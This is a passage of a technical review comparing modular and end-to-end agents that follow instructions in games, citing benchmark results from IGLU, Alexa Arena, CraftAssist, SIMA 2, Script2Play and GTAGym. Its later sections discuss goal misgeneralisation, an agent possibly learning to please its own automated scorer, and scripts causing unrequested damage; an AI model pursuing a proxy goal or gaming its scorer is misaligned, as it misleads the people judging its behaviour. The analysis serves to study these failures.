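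FelipeB's entry shows that improving one module may barely improve the whole agent. The new language model raised the BLEU score from 0.3 to 0.95, but the agent's F1 score rose only from 0.150 to 0.178. BLEU measures phrase overlap between the model's commands and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 0.95 is probably too high because the validation data included altered copies of training examples.

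### A modular agent overtakes the winner

Two years later, a modular agent called IGOR beat Happy Iglu's agent. *Instruction Following with Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in Virtual Environments* (Volovikova, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2024) describes IGOR, which kept the baseline's design of a language model, a fixed module that assigns subtasks, and a learned policy. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on the organisers' report, so they knew the task unusually well.

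On 41 test instructions, IGOR reached an F1 of 0.52, against 0.36 for Happy Iglu's agent. But IGOR could fly in that run, while Happy Iglu's agent, the contest winner, had to walk. When IGOR also had to walk, it scored 0.46. Scores from the contest also don't carry over to this test. Happy Iglu's agent rose from 0.254 in the contest to 0.36, while an entry built on the same language model as FelipeB's fell from 0.178 to 0.06.

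Much of IGOR's success seems to come from how the team prepared its data. The team had only 109 training instructions. They changed the output format so that a row of five red blocks became one box with a size instead of five separate positions, and they added recoloured and rotated examples. With the same type of language model, these changes raised the F1 of the predicted structures from 0.34 to 0.50. That 0.16 gain is larger than the 0.10 gap between the walking IGOR and Happy Iglu's agent. An end-to-end team could also have recoloured and rotated its examples, so the result doesn't show that the modular structure was responsible for IGOR's lead.

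A modular builder can also benefit from progress in language models. Madge and Poesio tested only the language half of the IGLU task, where the model must name the right blocks and positions but doesn't have to move. GPT-4 got 37.6% right with no training on the task, compared with 27.1% for the IGLU baseline. A developer could put such a model in front of the existing block-placing policy without retraining the policy.

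Unclear instructions may explain some of the low scores. *IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports that crowd workers marked 13% of 8,136 instructions in the contest's data as unclear. When three workers reviewed a sample of 100, they reached only "fair" agreement on which ones were unclear.

### The SimBot Challenge

In Amazon's Alexa Prize SimBot Challenge, ten university teams built agents that follow spoken orders in a simulated building with gadgets such as a freeze ray and a time machine. *Alexa Arena* (Gao, Thattai and colleagues, 2023) describes the simulator, which carries out the individual movements for the agent. For example, an agent can mark a fridge in the picture and choose "go to", and the simulator walks the agent there. Even an agent made of one network therefore isn't strictly end-to-end, because it doesn't control those movements.

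Gao and colleagues trained two baselines on 7,983 recorded sessions and tested them on 1,149 others. In the first, which they call neural-symbolic, a network names an action and an object, and a separate detector finds the object in the picture. In the second, one network predicts the action and outlines the object. They tested both with the instructions alone, and again with added questions and answers such as "Where is the bowl?" and "On the tan table next to the fan".

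| Agent | Instructions only | With questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate detector | 18.4% | 19.0% |
| Single network | 27.0% | 33.9% |

The answers helped the single network far more, probably because it can use a phrase like "next to the fan" when it outlines the object. But which design did better depended heavily on the task. When the agent had to freeze an object and deliver it, the version with the separate detector succeeded in 31.9% of sessions and the single network in 1.4%. When it had to break an object, the version with the separate detector succeeded in 0% and the single network in 28.9%. A test with a different mix of tasks could have reversed the overall result.

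#### Kingfisher

In *BEAST*, Chakraborty, Sidhu and colleagues describe the University of Illinois team Kingfisher's entry, which goes further in separating language from vision. A small network predicts a sequence of actions from the text alone, a detector then looks for each object, and rules handle explicit movement orders such as "turn left". The team chose this design because Arena's instructions were simple and the simulator already took care of walking. Training data was also easy to produce. The team generated 29,946 extra instructions from templates without recording matching pictures.

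A reduced version of Kingfisher that could not ask questions succeeded in 22.4% of the same 1,149 sessions. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that it nearly matched the single network, for which they list a success rate of 22.8% without questions and answers. Gao and colleagues report an average of 27.0% over three runs for the same baseline. The reduced version was 0.4 or 4.6 percentage points behind, depending on which figure is used.

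The agent's text model predicted the whole action sequence correctly for 76% of instructions in the recorded data. A session contains several instructions, so the chance of getting all of them right is lower. The agent also has to find the objects, and on the tasks where it did worst, the team attributes about half of the failures to objects the agent could not find.

#### Symbiote

Carnegie Mellon's entry, Symbiote, has two parsers. Cao, Pande and colleagues, in *Embodied Symbiotic Assistants that See, Act, Infer and Chat*, explain that hand-written rules try to interpret an order first. If no rule fits, a neural network rewrites the order as a series of simpler sentences, which the rules then turn into actions. To find out what each part contributes, the team removed them one at a time:

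| Version | Games completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 10 of 10 | 14.6 |
| Without the rule-based parser | 8 of 10 | 22.2 |
| Without the neural parser | 9 of 10 | 14.8 |
| Without the map of seen objects | 10 of 10 | 15.8 |

Cao and colleagues infer that the combination of parsers works best, but ten games per version are too few to show this. The full agent had no failures and the version without rules had two. If the two versions were equally good, both failures would still occur in the version without rules about 24% of the time (45 out of 190). The larger rise in the number of steps is better evidence that the rules help. The experiment only compares versions of a modular agent, so it can't show how an end-to-end agent would have done.

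*SEAGULL* (2023) presents another modular entry, which turns orders into logical forms and uses a neural network for vision. Several teams chose modular designs, but that isn't strong evidence that such designs work better in general, because Arena's built-in walking removes the part of the job hardest to script. The challenge also ranked teams by users' ratings from 1 to 5, and Chakraborty and colleagues found that these ratings improved a lot when the agent conversed better.

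### Running a program or learning to follow one

The biggest gap in favour of a modular agent comes from Sun, Wu and Lim (2020), in *Program Guided Agent*. Their world is a small grid with wood, iron, gold, rivers and merchants, and each task is a program such as:

```
if is_there[River]:
    mine(Wood)
    build_bridge()
```

The modular agent has a hand-written interpreter that keeps track of the current line. When the interpreter reaches a condition, a trained perception network checks whether it holds. When the interpreter reaches a subtask such as mine(Wood), a trained policy carries it out.

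The end-to-end agents had to learn all of this in one network. Some received the same programs, and others received English translations written by human annotators. All agents trained on 4,000 tasks. The team then tested them on 500 new tasks of similar length and 500 about twice as long. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Agent | Receives | Similar length | Twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
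| Modular | Program | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| End-to-end, LSTM | Program | 56.7% | 38.8% |
| End-to-end, tree network | Program | 50.1% | 42.2% |
| End-to-end, transformer | Program | 49.4% | 40.9% |
| End-to-end, LSTM | English | 54.9% | 32.4% |
| End-to-end, transformer | English | 52.5% | 38.2% |

(An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one word at a time. The tree network is built to follow the nesting of a program.)

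At every step, even during testing, the end-to-end agents received the correct answer to every possible condition, such as whether there was a river. The modular agent had to work out these answers with its perception network, so privileged state does not explain the gap. When the modular agent received pictures instead of exact grid data, it still completed 93.2% and 91.4% of the tasks.

The LSTM did only slightly better with programs than with English on tasks of similar length, so the ambiguity of English explains little of its difficulty. Its main difficulty was learning what "if" and "while" require and keeping track of how much of the program it had finished. The modular agent's interpreter handles both with fixed rules, which work as well for ten lines as for five. The modular agent's remaining failures were mostly in its learned policy, which, for example, failed more often when it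 had to reach cells near the edge of the map.

This is good evidence that running a program on fixed code generalises to longer tasks better than training a small network to imitate the interpreter. It is much weaker evidence about following instructions, because the modular agent received no English. A complete agent would also need a parser, and the best CraftAssist parser translated 61% of commands entirely correctly. With programs written by a parser that accurate, the modular agent would have completed very roughly 0.61 × 0.94, or 57%, of the shorter tasks, about the same as the LSTM that was given English instructions. A current language model would write such simple programs far more accurately, but a current end-to-end agent would also start from a model that can already interpret loops. The networks in the experiment had at most 2.6 million parameters and learned from a single reward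 at the end of each completed task.

*Hierarchical Control of Situated Agents through Natural Language* (Zhou, Yin and Neubig, 2022) found a similar advantage for programs in simulated homes. A planner turned the request into calls to a library of Python procedures, such as one for heating an object, and trained classifiers checked conditions such as whether the fridge was open. The agent clearly outperformed networks that choose one small action at a time, and it needed less training data. But it moved with a single "navigate" action, which for one of the two test sets relied on recorded coordinates of fixed furniture, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit came from the programs.

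### Tests that suit the scripts

All these comparisons depend on who wrote the tasks. Sun and colleagues generated theirs from the same small programming language that their interpreter runs, so no task could fall outside that language. One of Zhou and colleagues' two test sets contains only three types of question, generated from a limited number of templates, and three top-level procedures covered them all.

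IGOR's second test has the same problem. Volovikova and colleagues adapted Crafter, a 2D survival game. They drew up random lists of its achievements and had a language model rewrite each list as an instruction. For example, "Defeat Zombie" and "Make Iron Sword" became orders to vanquish an undead foe and forge an iron weapon. IGOR's language module only had to recover the original list, so every instruction was guaranteed to fit IGOR's format. In contrast, about 14% of the distinct commands people gave for CraftAssist did not fit its grammar. IGOR completed 60% of the Crafter instructions, against 36.4% for Dynalang, a learned agent that processes the words alongside the images.

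The work that goes into an agent is also hard to compare. Zhou needed about two hours to write the ten procedures for the other test set, after looking at a small sample of tasks. The first version left out the step of closing a laptop before picking it up, and adding one function call fixed this. Two hours is far less than the 2,424 hours of play that contractors recorded for Lumine, but the procedures cover only a few kinds of household chore and rely on a simulator that already has an action for picking things up.

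### What a fair experiment would hold constant

A fair experiment would change one part of the design at a time. It could use three agents built on the same language model:

1. The first writes a readable plan, and scripts carry it out.
2. The second writes the same kind of plan, and a learned policy carries it out.
3. The third has no plan. The instruction goes straight into a learned policy of the same size, trained on the same recordings.

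Comparing the first two would show the effect of the scripts, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the plan. All three would need the same controls and view of the game in training and testing. If the scripts can look up a house's position, the learned policies should receive it too, and if the learned policies have only the screen, the scripts should have to rely on a detector.

Each team should have the same computing time and the same number of working hours, including those spent on scripts, labels and recordings. The instructions should come from players who don't know how any of the agents work, and an instruction that an agent has no way to express should count as a failure. Tests in unseen commercial games would also be useful, since all the tests above used worlds that the developers knew in advance.

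The test also needs about 385 independent tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Alexa Arena's test set comes close, with 383 different tasks, each described by three people. Because Alexa Arena's results varied so much between task types, the experiment should also report each type separately.

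## Which design copes better with new instructions and new games?

Without an experiment like that, the best evidence on how agents handle anything new comes from separate tests of each design. "New" can mean four things in these tests. To an agent that already carries out "go to the blue house", a player could give:

- the same order in new words, such as "head over to that bluish cottage"
- a new combination of known orders, such as going to the blue house and then digging a hole beside it
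- a new kind of order, such as moving a rabbit into a box
- any order at all in a game the agent has never played.

### New words for a known order

The two papers on CraftAssist's parser measured this most directly. Jernite and colleagues trained the 2019 parser on template sentences and about 30,000 of the crowd workers' rewordings. They then tested it on fresh templates, fresh rewordings, 817 commands that players had typed to a bot in the game, and 1,265 commands that workers had invented outside the game. Srinet and colleagues instead trained the 2020 parser on 5,693 annotated real commands and kept another 1,000 for testing. The table shows how often each parser got the whole dictionary right.

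| Test sentences | 2019 parser | 2020 parser |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 98% | not tested |
| Crowd rewordings | 77% | not tested |
| In-game chat | 47% | 76% |
| Invented commands | 20% | 52% |

The 98% means little, because the parser only had to reverse the rules that generated the sentences. The rewordings are harder, but each keeps the meaning of a template, so they include no requests that the templates leave out. Players in the game could ask for anything. They also spent much of their time asking the bot to build things, so their mix of orders differed from the training data. When Jernite and colleagues matched the frequency of each type of order in training to the chat, accuracy on chat rose from 26% to 47% without any new sentences.

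In 2020, a network of the same type as in 2019 got 64% of the chat right after training on real commands. Starting from a language model pretrained on ordinary text raised this to 76%. The comparison with 2019 is rough because the test sentences and the grammar had also changed, but a few thousand real commands seem to have been more useful than 800,000 artificial ones.

The invented commands are longer than the chat, averaging 6.7 entries in the dictionary against 4.9. If the parser's errors on single entries are independent, its 76% on chat implies that it gets each entry right about 94.5% of the time, which would give 69% on the invented commands. So length explains only about a third of the drop to 52%, and the rest must come from what people wrote. For example, a worker imagining an order wrote "bot move to where the tree is", while a player in the game wrote "find tree".

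A clarifying question could correct some of the parser's errors. The correct dictionary was among the parser's two best guesses for 84% of the chat commands, so letting the player choose between them would raise accuracy from 76% to 84%. Even the 15 best guesses included the correct dictionary for only 91% of the commands.

Among the learned agents, SIMA 1 was limited to the words in its recordings. SIMA 2 can chop down a tree when given only an axe emoji and a tree emoji, or when the user draws a tree and asks it to interact with something similar. These are demonstrations, reported without success rates.

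In both designs, the improvement came from a model that had already learned language elsewhere. A modular agent can use a modern language model as its parser, so neither design now has a clear advantage in handling new wording. The modular agent can also leave that model unchanged, whereas training on gameplay reduced some of SIMA 2's general ability. According to *SIMA 2*, the finished agent scored, in relative terms, 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15% lower on mathematics and 20% lower on science questions.

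### New combinations of known orders

Fixed code has an advantage here. The interpreter that Sun and colleagues wrote for their grid world completed 92% of programs twice as long as those in training, while the end-to-end networks completed about 40%. In CraftAssist, the stack of tasks lets two scripts work together even if nobody has tested them as a pair.

However, the parser must first work out how the parts of the sentence fit together, and the 2020 parser was weak at this. In "build a house by the lake", the phrase "by the lake" specifies where to build, but in "destroy the house by the lake" it specifies which house to destroy. Srinet and colleagues found that the parser often recognised that a sentence mentioned a location but confused these two uses. It also had trouble recognising orders to repeat something, because people can phrase a stopping condition in many ways. An error like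 this produces a valid dictionary for the wrong task, which the scripts then carry out as specified.

SIMA 2 can follow some combinations of instructions that its training did not cover. In one example, the user told it to go to the second floor, turn left into a room with a tentacle, and fetch a virtual-reality headset from the end of the hall. The agent did each step in turn and reported its progress. SIMA 2's tests also include chains of instructions, in which the agent gets each instruction only after completing the previous one and must complete them all.

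Long sequences of tasks are hard for any agent that is unreliable on single tasks. *Lumine* reports a success rate above 80% on short tasks, including some with unfamiliar objectives. If an agent succeeded at 80% of tasks and its failures were independent, it would complete five in a row 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Lumine can still finish a story that takes hours because such games usually let a player retry a failed step. An agent asked to do five tasks in a row may not be able to retry each one, for instance if it uses up a rare item or knocks down the wrong wall.

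*GameHorizon Suite* (2026) tests part of this skill separately. Its recordings of big-budget games have instructions at three time scales, with a new short-term instruction every 2.63 seconds on average. Thousands of multiple-choice questions test whether a model can pick the right action, break a long instruction into shorter ones, and keep its answers consistent across the time scales. A model could do well on these questions and still fail when playing, so the suite also has a track in which agents play short subtasks.

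### New kinds of order

Improving the parser can't help with an order that its grammar can't represent. Even a perfect parser can only label an order to move a rabbit into a box as OTHERACTION.

About 14% of distinct commands were labeled OTHERACTION, so CraftAssist could carry out at most 86%. The 76% accuracy on chat slightly overstates how many commands the bot could carry out, because it includes commands correctly labeled OTHERACTION. If the parser is equally accurate on all commands, only about 65% of distinct chat commands (0.76 × 0.86) both get a correct dictionary and request an action the bot has.

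Program-writing agents can go beyond a fixed list of orders, but only as far as the game's interface allows. A learned policy has no list of permitted orders. It can produce any sequence of key presses, so in principle it can do anything a player can.

In practice, its training data also limits it, as a recent experiment shows. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Script2Play, an agent from the game company Roblox and Pennsylvania State University that learned without recordings of human play. A coding agent writes small games and a scripted "teacher" for each one. The teacher reads the exact game state but plays through keyboard and mouse. Recordings of its successful runs are then used to train a network that receives only the instruction and the screen.

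The team trained seven versions on different combinations of three skills, then tested them on three unfamiliar games that each mainly required one of those skills. The table shows five of the versions, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Trained on | Monster Shoot (shooting) | Obstacle Run (running and jumping) | Last Stand (dodging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Running and jumping | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
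| Dodging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Shooting and dodging | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Random actions | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The agents coped with new graphics and a new game engine, but not with a skill missing from their training. An agent trained only to dodge scored nothing at shooting, although both tasks used the same keys and mouse. These were small models trained only by imitation, and a larger model may be able to work out more for itself. In *The Gunk*, an adventure game absent from SIMA 2's training, the player cleans up slime with a suction device unlike anything in the training games. SIMA 2 worked out how to use it from the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD".

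The table also shows that teaching a network something new can make it worse at what it already does. Adding running and jumping to the version trained on shooting and dodging cut its score in Last Stand from 0.81 to 0.43, because the agent kept moving forward and fell. In CraftAssist, a new script for jumping would not change the old script for dodging. The developers would still have to retrain the parser, but they could rerun the old scripts' tests and expect the same results.

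#### Scripts as teachers

Script2Play combines the two designs, which makes new skills easier to teach. Its scripts determine what the agent does during training, and the finished agent runs without them. This suits commercial games, where a script usually can't read the game's internal data.

The games come in pairs that share a scene but have different instructions, such as to shoot all the red targets or all the blue ones. The system discards a game if a teacher that shoots the wrong colour still passes. So the network can't learn these tasks from the picture alone, which avoids a weakness of ordinary recordings of play.

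Liu and colleagues trained the same model on about 8.7 hours of either human or scripted Minecraft play, then tested it on 136 Minecraft tasks that neither set of recordings covered. The version trained on scripted play scored 10 to 18 percentage points higher, depending on how long it was trained. People pause, wander and make mistakes, and the networks copy this too. However, a version trained on 40 hours of human play was better at using menus.

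### New games

A parser with scripts can't start on a new game until someone has written scripts for it. A program-writing agent needs a new set of functions, which may be quick to write for someone with access to the game's code. Maniar and Banatt call this easy even for unreleased games like the one Buddy played. But a player who buys a commercial game normally doesn't have that access. An agent that uses the screen, keyboard and mouse can start on almost any game at once, though it may play badly.

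#### SIMA 2 in Minecraft and ASKA

SIMA 2's developers excluded two games from all of its gameplay training. One was *Minecraft*, where they tested it on 50 types of task from the MineDojo collection, each in 15 worlds. The other was *ASKA*, a game about building a Viking village that appeared in June 2024.

In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 types of task, including mining coal and fighting zombies. A type presumably counts even if the agent failed in most of the 15 worlds, so this isn't a 52% success rate. SIMA 1 completed only two types, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. In *ASKA*, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up something right beside it, while SIMA 2 could find a campfire in the distance and use unfamiliar menus. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games.

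Gemini was trained on a lot of text about Minecraft before its gameplay training, so SIMA 2 had general knowledge of the game even though it hadn't been trained to play it. *ASKA* is probably the better test of a completely new game, although it shares many activities with the training games, such as gathering wood and building.

The team also recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or *ASKA*. On their first attempts, they succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 of the Minecraft tasks and 32% on 25 of the *ASKA* tasks. The paper suggests that SIMA 2's first performance in a new game is approaching that of a new human player, but it warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People mostly failed because they ran out of time, while the agent failed because it explored badly. People also learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks, so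 the team counted only first attempts. After ten minutes, the agent would probably compare much less well with people, unless it could also learn from its attempts.

#### Learning a new game by practice

SIMA 2 can learn from its attempts through further training, but not during play. The team set this up in *ASKA* with two additional Gemini models. One proposes tasks that seem achievable from the current situation. SIMA 2 attempts them, and the other model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The scored attempts then become training data, and the cycle repeats without human demonstrations.

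The team first tested this on a fixed set of tasks. At the start, SIMA 2 succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with several hours of experience in the game. It had learned, for example, to put out a campfire and find a rain collector.

These scores came from the model whose scores had guided the training, so the agent may partly have learned to do whatever that model scores highly. A separate test gives better evidence. After a version of the training in which Gemini also chose the tasks, people gave the agent step-by-step instructions for progressing through the game. It got as far as building a shelter within an hour, much further than the original SIMA 2 got.

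This could make it much easier to adapt an end-to-end agent to a new game. But after such practice, *ASKA* is no longer new to the agent, so the result shows that the agent can learn but doesn't show that it generalises better.

#### Does an agent need training on gameplay at all?

In 2025, general-purpose models seemed to need gameplay training to act in 3D games. *SIMA 2* tested two ordinary Gemini models, without that training, on tasks from the SIMA 2 agent's training games. Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% and the larger Pro at 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. The paper concludes that skill at acting in a 3D world does not emerge from training on text and images alone.

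A year later that conclusion no longer holds, at least for Minecraft. On the OpenHA tasks, which cover moving and mining, using menus, and fighting, Liu and colleagues found these success rates:

| Model | Training on gameplay | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | None specifically for this | 82.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | None specifically for this | 74.3% |
| Script2Play | 150 hours, scripted | 69.6% |
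| Claude Opus 5.5 | None specifically for this | 68.9% |
| OpenHA | About 145 hours, human | 31.5% |

These tasks differ from the ones the older Gemini models failed, so the two sets of results don't measure progress exactly. But a general model can now beat agents trained to play Minecraft.

Speed is the main remaining reason to train a smaller model. *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds tasks from the missions of *Grand Theft Auto V* in a 3D environment that runs in a web browser. By default, the game pauses while the model computes its next action, and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 62.1% of the environment's 103 tasks this way. When the game kept running, the model completed 39.8%. Its success rate stayed at 100% for walking to a destination and finding the way through a building, but fell to zero for following a target, stopping a target and escaping from the police.

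#### How far training in one game carries over

Lumine, trained only on *Genshin Impact*, finished a 100-minute mission in *Wuthering Waves* and the roughly five-hour first chapter of *Honkai: Star Rail*. Both games share many conventions with *Genshin Impact*, and *Honkai: Star Rail* comes from the same company, so Lumine could reuse some of what it had learned. Lumine 2 completed an expansion of *Cyberpunk 2077* without having trained on that expansion. An expansion has new places and missions but mostly the same controls, so this is a weaker test than a different game would be. All three tests measured whether the agents could finish a story rather than how well they followed a player's orders.

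Script2Play trained in Minecraft and Roblox, and Liu and colleagues tested it in OmniGameArena, a set of small games made with another engine. Script2Play averaged 0.64 across five of these games, compared with 0.36 for the best GameScaling model, which had trained on 1,600 hours of human play. *NitroGen*, which can't read the instructions, scored 0.06 despite training on 40,000 hours of play from over 1,000 games. The games paused for each action, so an agent's response speed didn't affect its score.

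But these games were not equally new to all the agents. Liu and colleagues chose which skills to train partly based on what public benchmarks require. In a side experiment, an older model they trained only on scripted Minecraft play averaged just 0.03 in the same five games. So an agent can probably carry a skill over to a new game if its training covered that skill in varied settings, and the number of training hours probably matters less.

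Chen and colleagues found something similar when they used reinforcement learning to train an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 50 generated tasks that involved walking to a destination. Its success rate on new walking tasks rose from 54% to 73%, and it also improved at climbing and at tasks in the water. Its success rate stayed at 3% for driving and zero for flying, and fell slightly for shooting. On 100 tasks in the real *Grand Theft Auto V*, success rose from 15% to 23%, a gain small enough that some of it could be due to chance. Before this training, the model completed about 25% of the rebuilt 3D tasks, compared with 15% of the tasks in the real game, so the rebuilt environment may be easier.

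### The cost of attempting everything

A learned policy π(a | o, l) gives a probability to every action for any instruction l, so it always produces a next key press, even when it can't carry out the instruction. CraftAssist's parser can return OTHERACTION, which lets the player know at once that the bot has no such action. The parser can mistake an impossible order for a possible one, and a valid order can still fail, but the developers can print the whole list of actions. No such list exists for SIMA 2, so a player who knows that it can do 26 of 50 types of task in Minecraft still has to try the next order to find out whether the agent can do it.

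The boundary also runs through places where people would not expect one. The best agent that Chen and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Astra, completed 70.9% of all 150 tasks, against 89.8% for people:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to a destination | 100% | 100% |
| Following a moving target | 94% | 100% |
| Driving to a destination | 72% | 90% |
| Stopping a moving target | 41% | 82% |
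| Escaping from pursuers | 25% | 81% |
| Flying an aircraft and landing | 8% | 46% |

A player who has seen the agent follow a car almost perfectly would reasonably expect it to stop one too, because these are related skills for a person and the agent accepts both orders in the same way. In one flight, a GPT model found the runway but corrected a steep descent too late and crashed, so even an agent that is clearly heading for the right place may still fail to complete the task.

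SIMA 2 can ask a question when an order is ambiguous, but an agent may be unable to carry out even a clear one. Agents can also lose track of their instructions. In one of the rebuilt missions, the model Kimi K3 correctly identified a rooftop as its destination. After the software around it shortened its record of the session, it pursued a driving goal instead, and a later summary omitted the rooftop.

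## Can a person predict what the agent will do?

A player may know that an agent can carry out an order and still not foresee how it will do so. With "go to the blue house", the player would have to predict:

- what the agent takes the order to mean, including which house it picks
- which route it takes
- what else it changes along the way
- when it stops, and what it does afterwards.

In a modular agent with scripts, fixed code determines the last three once the parser and the memory search have settled the meaning, so someone who knows the code and the map can work them out. In an end-to-end agent, one network determines all four, and a person mostly has to judge from its past behavior.

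### What the agent takes the order to mean

Suppose a player tells CraftAssist to "destroy the house by the lake" and the parser leaves out the lake. If the only object tagged "house" in the bot's memory stands on a hill, nothing triggers a clarifying question from the Interpreter. The Destroy task then takes apart the wrong house. Someone watching would get no warning from the bot's movements, because it would move the same way if it were destroying the right one.

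The parser in Gray and colleagues' design depends only on the text, so a sentence that it parses incorrectly should produce the same wrong dictionary wherever the bot is standing. A player who has seen the mistake once knows to reword the order.

A learned policy can get an order wrong in another way, by responding to the scene and largely ignoring the words. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, tested how well a robot model does if it never sees an instruction, either in training or in the test. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks it succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. They repeated this on LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks in four groups:

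| Tasks | With instructions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 24 tabletop tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three LIBERO groups, each scene has only one task, so a model can infer the task from the image alone. In LIBERO Goal, the same bowls, stove and drawer can appear with "put bowl in drawer" or "put bowl on stove", and the model without instructions nearly always fails. A high score on the other groups is therefore almost no evidence that a robot follows instructions.

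Lian and colleagues explain this with an inequality from information theory:

I(l; a | v) = H(l | v) − H(l | a, v) ≤ H(l | v)

H(l | v) measures how uncertain the instruction l remains once the picture v is known. I(l; a | v) measures how much the action a reveals about the instruction beyond what the picture reveals. If four instructions are equally likely in a scene, H(l | v) is 2 bits. If only one instruction ever occurs there, both quantities are zero, and a network that imitates recordings of such scenes can reach the lowest possible loss without using the instruction.

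This experiment proves that many tests don't require language, but it doesn't prove that ordinary models ignore instructions, because the model that received none had also been trained without them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tests this more directly by removing the instruction from several robot models that had already been trained. They still scored highly on LIBERO. When the instruction named an unusual target in a familiar scene, the robot arms sometimes reached for the object from the familiar task.

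The words of an instruction can also have too much influence. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes models in which the instruction triggers a familiar movement but doesn't help the robot find the named object. If someone has moved a bowl, such a robot may reach for where it used to be.

Game agents may have less of this problem, because an open-world scene allows more possible instructions than a table with one bowl on it, but recordings of free play have some of the same weakness. Developers can counter it with training tasks that share a scene but have different instructions, as Liu and colleagues did. Lian and colleagues instead changed the training objective to reward the model when its internal plan for the action made the instruction easier to guess. This raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% on a test with unfamiliar scenes.

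### Goals that coincide in training

An agent can also learn a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. Langosco, Koch and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Their agents take no instructions, and training rewards each one for a single goal.

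In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin, which in training always lies at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent still dodged the monsters competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They got similar results in three other games:

- A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
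- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent that earned rewards only for opening chests had trained where keys were scarce. With plenty of keys, it collected all of them before it opened the remaining chests.

Someone who watched the CoinRun agent on a thousand training levels could not tell whether its goal was to get the coin or to go right, because both goals produce the same behaviour there. Even a test with moved coins can mislead, because the coin often lies on the agent's way. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with standard training picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the trained agent being better at staying alive.

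More varied training helps, but it is hard to say in advance how much variety a given task needs. The CoinRun agent improved greatly when just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in the maze, the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

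*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why training on a few unusual levels may not be enough. Standard training maximises the average reward. If the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, an agent that ignores it there loses at most about 0.1% of that average, so training barely corrects it. The paper proposes concentrating training on levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible result and the agent's own. An agent that runs past the misplaced coin has high regret on those levels, so it would train on them more often.

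A player tells an instructable agent its goal in words, but the agent has to learn from examples what the words mean, and it can learn the wrong meaning. If the blue house always stood at the end of the road in the recordings, the agent could learn that "go to the blue house" means "walk to the end of the road". In CraftAssist, the target of the walk is a set of coordinates that anyone can look up.

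### Routes and side effects

Surprises in a script tend to come from choices its programmer made for every order at once. According to Gray and colleagues, CraftAssist's Move task "destroys and replaces blocks if necessary to reach a destination". The order "go to the blue house" does not include breaking anything. But if the stored coordinates lie inside the house and there is no open way in, breaking a wall counts as necessary, though a person would probably stop at the door.

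"Replaces" suggests that the bot puts the blocks back once it is through, so the damage would be temporary. But tasks can be interrupted between any two steps, so a new order that arrives before the blocks are back could presumably leave a hole.

The Destroy task has a similar problem. CraftAssist stores a house and a garden wall touching it as one object, so an order to destroy the house can destroy the wall too. This can happen even when the parse is correct and the script runs as written, because the player thinks of the house and wall as separate objects.

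A policy that imitates people is partly protected against this, because players rarely smash a wall to visit a house. Reinforcement learning weakens that protection if the reward depends only on the outcome. According to *SIMA 2*, the scoring that guided the agent's practice in *ASKA* also took into account whether it avoided unnecessary actions.

The route of a learned policy can depend on things that no player can see. *GameWAM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that follows instructions in Minecraft from the screen. It chooses its next actions by gradually turning a set of random numbers into key presses and camera movements. Guo and colleagues varied only these numbers, keeping the picture and everything else fixed, and found that the slowly changing part of the numbers largely determined which way the camera turned. When they replaced that part with the one from another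 set, the camera's overall left-right turn followed the new numbers in 94.8% of trials.

The agent sometimes spun on the spot and completed almost nothing. It was reusing one set of random numbers every time it planned, so a slight pull to the left added up. Drawing new numbers for each plan largely stopped the spinning, but the numbers still affect each turn. Two runs with the same instruction and the same screen can therefore start in different directions for no reason visible in the game.

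### How errors add up over a run

Two calculations with invented figures illustrate how the reliability of each design depends on its parts. Suppose a modular agent's parser is right 90% of the time, its memory search 90% and its script 98%. If the errors are independent, the whole order succeeds with probability

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.79.

Now suppose a learned policy takes 30 actions a second, and each action has a 0.1% chance of being a fatal error. Over ten seconds, or 300 actions, it survives with probability

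0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74.

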